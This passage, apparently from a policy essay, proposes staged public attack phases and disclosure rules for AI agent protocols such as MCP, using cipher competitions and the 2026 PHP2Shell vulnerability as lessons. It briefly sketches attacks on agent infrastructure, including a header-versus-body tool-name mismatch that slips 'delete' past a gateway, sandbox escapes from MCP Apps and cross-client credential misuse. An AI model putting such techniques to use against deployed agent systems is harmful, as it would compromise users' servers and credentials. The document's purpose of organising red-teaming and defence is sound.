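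Even a short attack phase would barely fit into the new calendar. Attackers would have about eleven weeks with the stable text before a release, but only about six with the test SDKs. In the last month, each repair would need a full vote of the Core Maintainers. That leaves about two weeks in which people could attack the code and the maintainers could fix it without a full vote.

Delay can also weaken security. Bernstein's "Risk #1" in cryptography is that people don't use it. Android began requiring encrypted storage in 2015 but exempted devices that ran AES too slowly, and Google offered those devices a faster method only in 2019. That gap shows what can happen when people have no acceptable secure option, although slow review did not cause it. If MCP's maintainers held back a popular feature for a year, vendors could add their own versions of it, each with different rules and no public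 review.

A long phase can also delay repairs. The check that protects MCP clients against mix-up attacks was ready as a proposal in March 2026 and reached the specification in July. A year-long phase for the whole version would have left the old rules in place until 2027. Urgent security fixes should therefore go out immediately, and attackers can test them afterwards.

For everything else, another month of attack is worthwhile if the chance of finding a serious flaw in that month, multiplied by the harm and expense avoided by finding it before release, exceeds the loss caused by the delay. Late discovery is expensive for authorization rules, which are hard to change after release, but much less so for a tool server that its developer can patch in an afternoon.

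### What to freeze and when to attack again

Attackers need a target that stays the same while they work. The organizers should freeze the specification, the SDKs and every library they load, the default settings, and the model version in any test client. Zheng and colleagues did part of this by naming the SDK version they tested for each protocol. They warn that one-time audits become outdated as protocols change, so their tool links each test to the specification passage it is based on. When maintainers edit a passage, they can see which tests to run again.

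A change to one part of a specification can affect the security of another. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, MCP's HTTP transport made up for a missing protection in session handling. A later change to the transport could have exposed that gap even if the session rules stayed the same. The July 2026 version changed the transport and removed protocol-level sessions, so the earlier result is weak evidence about that version.

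A small change in an SDK can matter just as much. The July version puts the tool's name in a header, where a gateway can read it without opening the message. Model Context Protocol requires servers to reject a request if the header and body don't match. If an SDK update accidentally dropped that check, an attacker could write "search" in the header and "delete" in the body, and a gateway that checked only the header would let the request through.

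A tiered schedule would give the most time to the parts that are hardest to change later. The schedule below is an illustration that no project has adopted.

| Part | Attack phase | Changes that reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Core rules, such as authorization and identity | Six months, with a paid contest in the last four weeks | Any change to a security claim or a rule that the claim depends on |
| Extension to a protocol | Four to six weeks | A change to the extension or to a core rule it uses |
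| Official SDK | Four weeks for a major version, automated tests for the rest | New default settings, or new code that handles untrusted input |
| Tool server | Automated tests for each release | New permissions or network access, which call for a short human review |
| Model in the test client | Replay of earlier successful attacks and one week of new ones | Any new model version |

A six-month attack phase for the core rules need not delay scheduled releases. The maintainers could open the phase when they accept a proposal and include the change in the first release after the phase ends, while other features go out on time.

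MCP is becoming better suited to this division. Its maintainers now give extensions their own repositories and version numbers, so each extension can have its own attack phase. One official extension, MCP Apps, lets a server supply an interactive page that the client displays in a sandbox, which is meant to isolate the page from everything else. Attackers could spend four weeks trying to escape the sandbox without delaying the rest of MCP.

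The lengths in the table are guesses. If organizers recorded when each finding arrived and when people later found the flaws that attackers had missed, they could estimate p(M) for agent protocols and adjust the schedule. They could also extend a phase automatically, for example by two weeks whenever someone reports a serious flaw in its final two weeks. Extensions are common even in well-planned competitions. Bernstein planned five years for CAESAR, a competition for authenticated encryption, and it took six, partly because submitters and attackers asked for more time.

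### Who should run it

The organizer needs enough expertise to judge attacks, enough independence to accept unwelcome results and some way to stop a release, and none of the obvious candidates has all three.

| Organizer | Expertise | Independence | Power to refuse release |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Long experience with cipher competitions, but its work on agents is new | Sells no product, but other agencies can influence it | Can decline to endorse a protocol, but does not control MCP or A2A |
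| IETF | Strong in protocol design, with a panel for formal analysis | Open process, but many participants work for vendors | Controls only its own standards |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Close to the people who maintain MCP | Vendor-neutral, but responsible for the protocol under attack | Would need the Core Maintainers to accept a new rule |
| Paid independent body | Can hire specialists for each phase | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Only what a contract gives it |

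Moving MCP to the IETF would bring in experienced reviewers, but TLS 1.3 took more than four years there. NIST would bring credibility, though it misplaced its trust in the NSA when it standardized Dual_EC_DRBG.

CAESAR offers a model for the panel of judges. Bernstein recruited 17 cryptographers from universities, companies and a government agency and served as their non-voting secretary. Members had to base their decisions on published analyses, and designers who lobbied them privately could expect to be disqualified. Members did not have to publish analyses themselves, because Bernstein feared that such a requirement would discourage experts from joining. He also required designers to explain how someone could hide a weakness in their cipher. A dishonest designer could lie, but others could look for gaps in the explanation.

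An audit of the programming language PHP shows how to separate the payer from the people under review. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, commissioned the audit of PHP's source code in 2024. A non-profit organized it, and the security company Quarkslab carried it out over two months. According to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), the budget still restricted the auditors to the most critical parts of the code.

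For MCP, a mixture is probably the most practical arrangement. The Agentic AI Foundation could raise money from several companies and hire an independent body to run the phase, and a panel with no stake in the release date could judge the results. The Core Maintainers would still write the protocol. They would agree beforehand not to release a feature while the panel considered a serious break unresolved, and they could break that agreement only in public.

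### A rule for releasing or holding back

PHP also shows why the panel needs a deadline. While fixing a problem from the 2024 audit, a developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request reached the memory limit at the wrong moment. Nobody then knew how to exploit this. The security team developed several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software, creating new ways to crash servers or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work on the repair stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a "structural failure" and attributes it to the decision process and a lack of staff. The team has begun moving to majority decisions.

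An attack phase could avoid the same deadlock with a rule like this, again an illustration:

1. The panel confirms a break if it can reproduce the attack or verify the argument. Disputes go to a majority vote within two weeks, and the panel publishes its reasons.
2. A confirmed break of a published claim blocks the affected feature. The maintainers can repair the feature or remove it. They can withdraw the claim only if it is not essential, and they have to tell developers what the protocol no longer protects.
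3. Each repair gets at least two more weeks of attack, covering the changed part and everything that depends on it. The organizers also rerun every earlier successful attack.
4. If the maintainers have not agreed on a repair within 60 days, the feature leaves the release.

Developers can remove a feature before release because nobody depends on it yet. PHP's developers could not remove memory management from a language already used on most of the web.

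The extra two weeks are useful even for a small repair, because repairs often fail. PHP finally released patches for this flaw and a related one in October 2026. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP had to fix seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of them caused by an incomplete October repair. The same mistake could occur in many places in PHP's code, and its developers had known that missing even one would mean another release.

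A version that passes should carry a checkable statement, such as "no unresolved break of the five listed claims when the phase closed on 1 March". Words such as "secure" or "certified" would promise too much. The organizers need to withdraw the statement if someone breaks a claim later. eSTREAM, a European competition for stream ciphers, selected eight designs in 2008 and removed one, F-FCSR, five months later because attackers had broken it.

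### When a flaw also affects software in use

Cipher candidates have no users, so anyone can safely publish an attack on one immediately. An attack on a draft agent protocol may also work on the version already in use, so the organizers need two ways to handle reports. They should publish a flaw that exists only in the draft as soon as the panel confirms it, so other attackers can learn from it. If the flaw also affects released software, they should use coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports it privately and everyone involved agrees on a date to publish the fix and the details together.

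PHP's October emergency shows how this can go wrong. The security company Calif began a new audit of PHP on 30 July 2026. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported a way to run code on a server by exploiting the memory flaw that developers had noticed in 2024. On common server setups, an attacker needed no login. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day. This flaw and a related one later became known as PHP2Shell.

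The repair took 71 days to reach the public, and writing it was only part of the work. PHP's developers publish source code, but most people install packages prepared by others. In the interview *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, explains that the repair therefore had to go through Linux distributors such as Debian and Red Hat and then into ready-made server images. The team also helped adapt it for old, unsupported versions of PHP. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules to protect sites that could not update immediately.

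Many people therefore knew about the flaws before the public did, and the secret came out in stages:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tried to exploit PHP2Shell |
| 20 October | A user of the Hacker News forum posted the flaws' official identifiers and said they allowed attackers to take over servers |
| 20–21 October | A video that Calif had published by mistake, showing the attack working, spread online even after its deletion |
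| 21 October | The company Chainguard released repaired software more than six hours before the agreed time |
| 21 October | PHP released the patches, a day earlier than first planned |

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) attributes the first observation to Amazon. Either the secret had already leaked by 17 October or someone had found the flaw independently.

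Chainguard had received the patch in advance, like other distributors. Its chief executive argued that reports of working exploits justified the early release, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing. Amazon's observation partly supports the company's argument. But the early release protected only Chainguard's customers, and it let anyone work out the flaw by comparing the patched software with the old version. Dusch warned that people can now turn a patch into an attack much faster than before.

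The PHP Foundation checked several supposed exploits that circulated on the evening of 20 October and found that none worked (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that widespread attack attempts began shortly after the patches came out. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. By the end of the month, Whittaker (2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*) judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. It is hard to tell whether the emergency measures prevented this or the flaws were harder to exploit than people feared.

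Greig cites an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. Agent infrastructure would probably have the same problem, since developers abandon tool servers and many applications include old copies of an SDK.

### Handling such a flaw during an attack phase

Suppose an attacker finds that a draft of MCP lets one client use another's credentials, and the current version has the same flaw. The organizers could handle it as follows:

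1. The attacker reports it through a private channel and receives a dated receipt, which protects their claim to the prize.
2. The organizers check which released versions have the flaw and tell the maintainers of the affected SDKs.
3. The maintainers prepare repairs for the current version before they change the public draft, because a change to the draft would reveal the flaw to anyone who compared the two texts.
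4. A few large client developers and hosting companies receive the repair shortly before its release.
5. The maintainers publish the repairs on the agreed date, and the attacker can publish the details.

Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If 50 organizations receive the repair and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With ten organizations, it is about 10%. But a short list leaves out smaller companies, whose users then have to wait. The organizers could give most companies only a date to prepare for, and send the repair to those that need time to package it.

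They also need a plan for leaks. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that PHP's security team publicly reserved the right to release the patch early if details came out or attacks began. An attack phase could adopt the same condition and have a temporary defence ready from the start. Gateways that read MCP's new headers could block a dangerous tool or type of request while developers updated their servers, much as Cloudflare's rules did for PHP. This would not help with a flaw that attackers could exploit through ordinary requests.

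Findings should stay secret only for a limited time, such as the 90 days that Padilla gave developers of MCP servers. Without a limit, the maintainers could keep a serious flaw private until after a launch, and the new version would appear to have passed. The panel could publish the number of confirmed breaks still under embargo without describing them, and an embargoed break would block the draft like any other. Repairs to the current version can't wait as the draft can, because users need them as soon as they are ready, even if attackers have had only a few days to test them.
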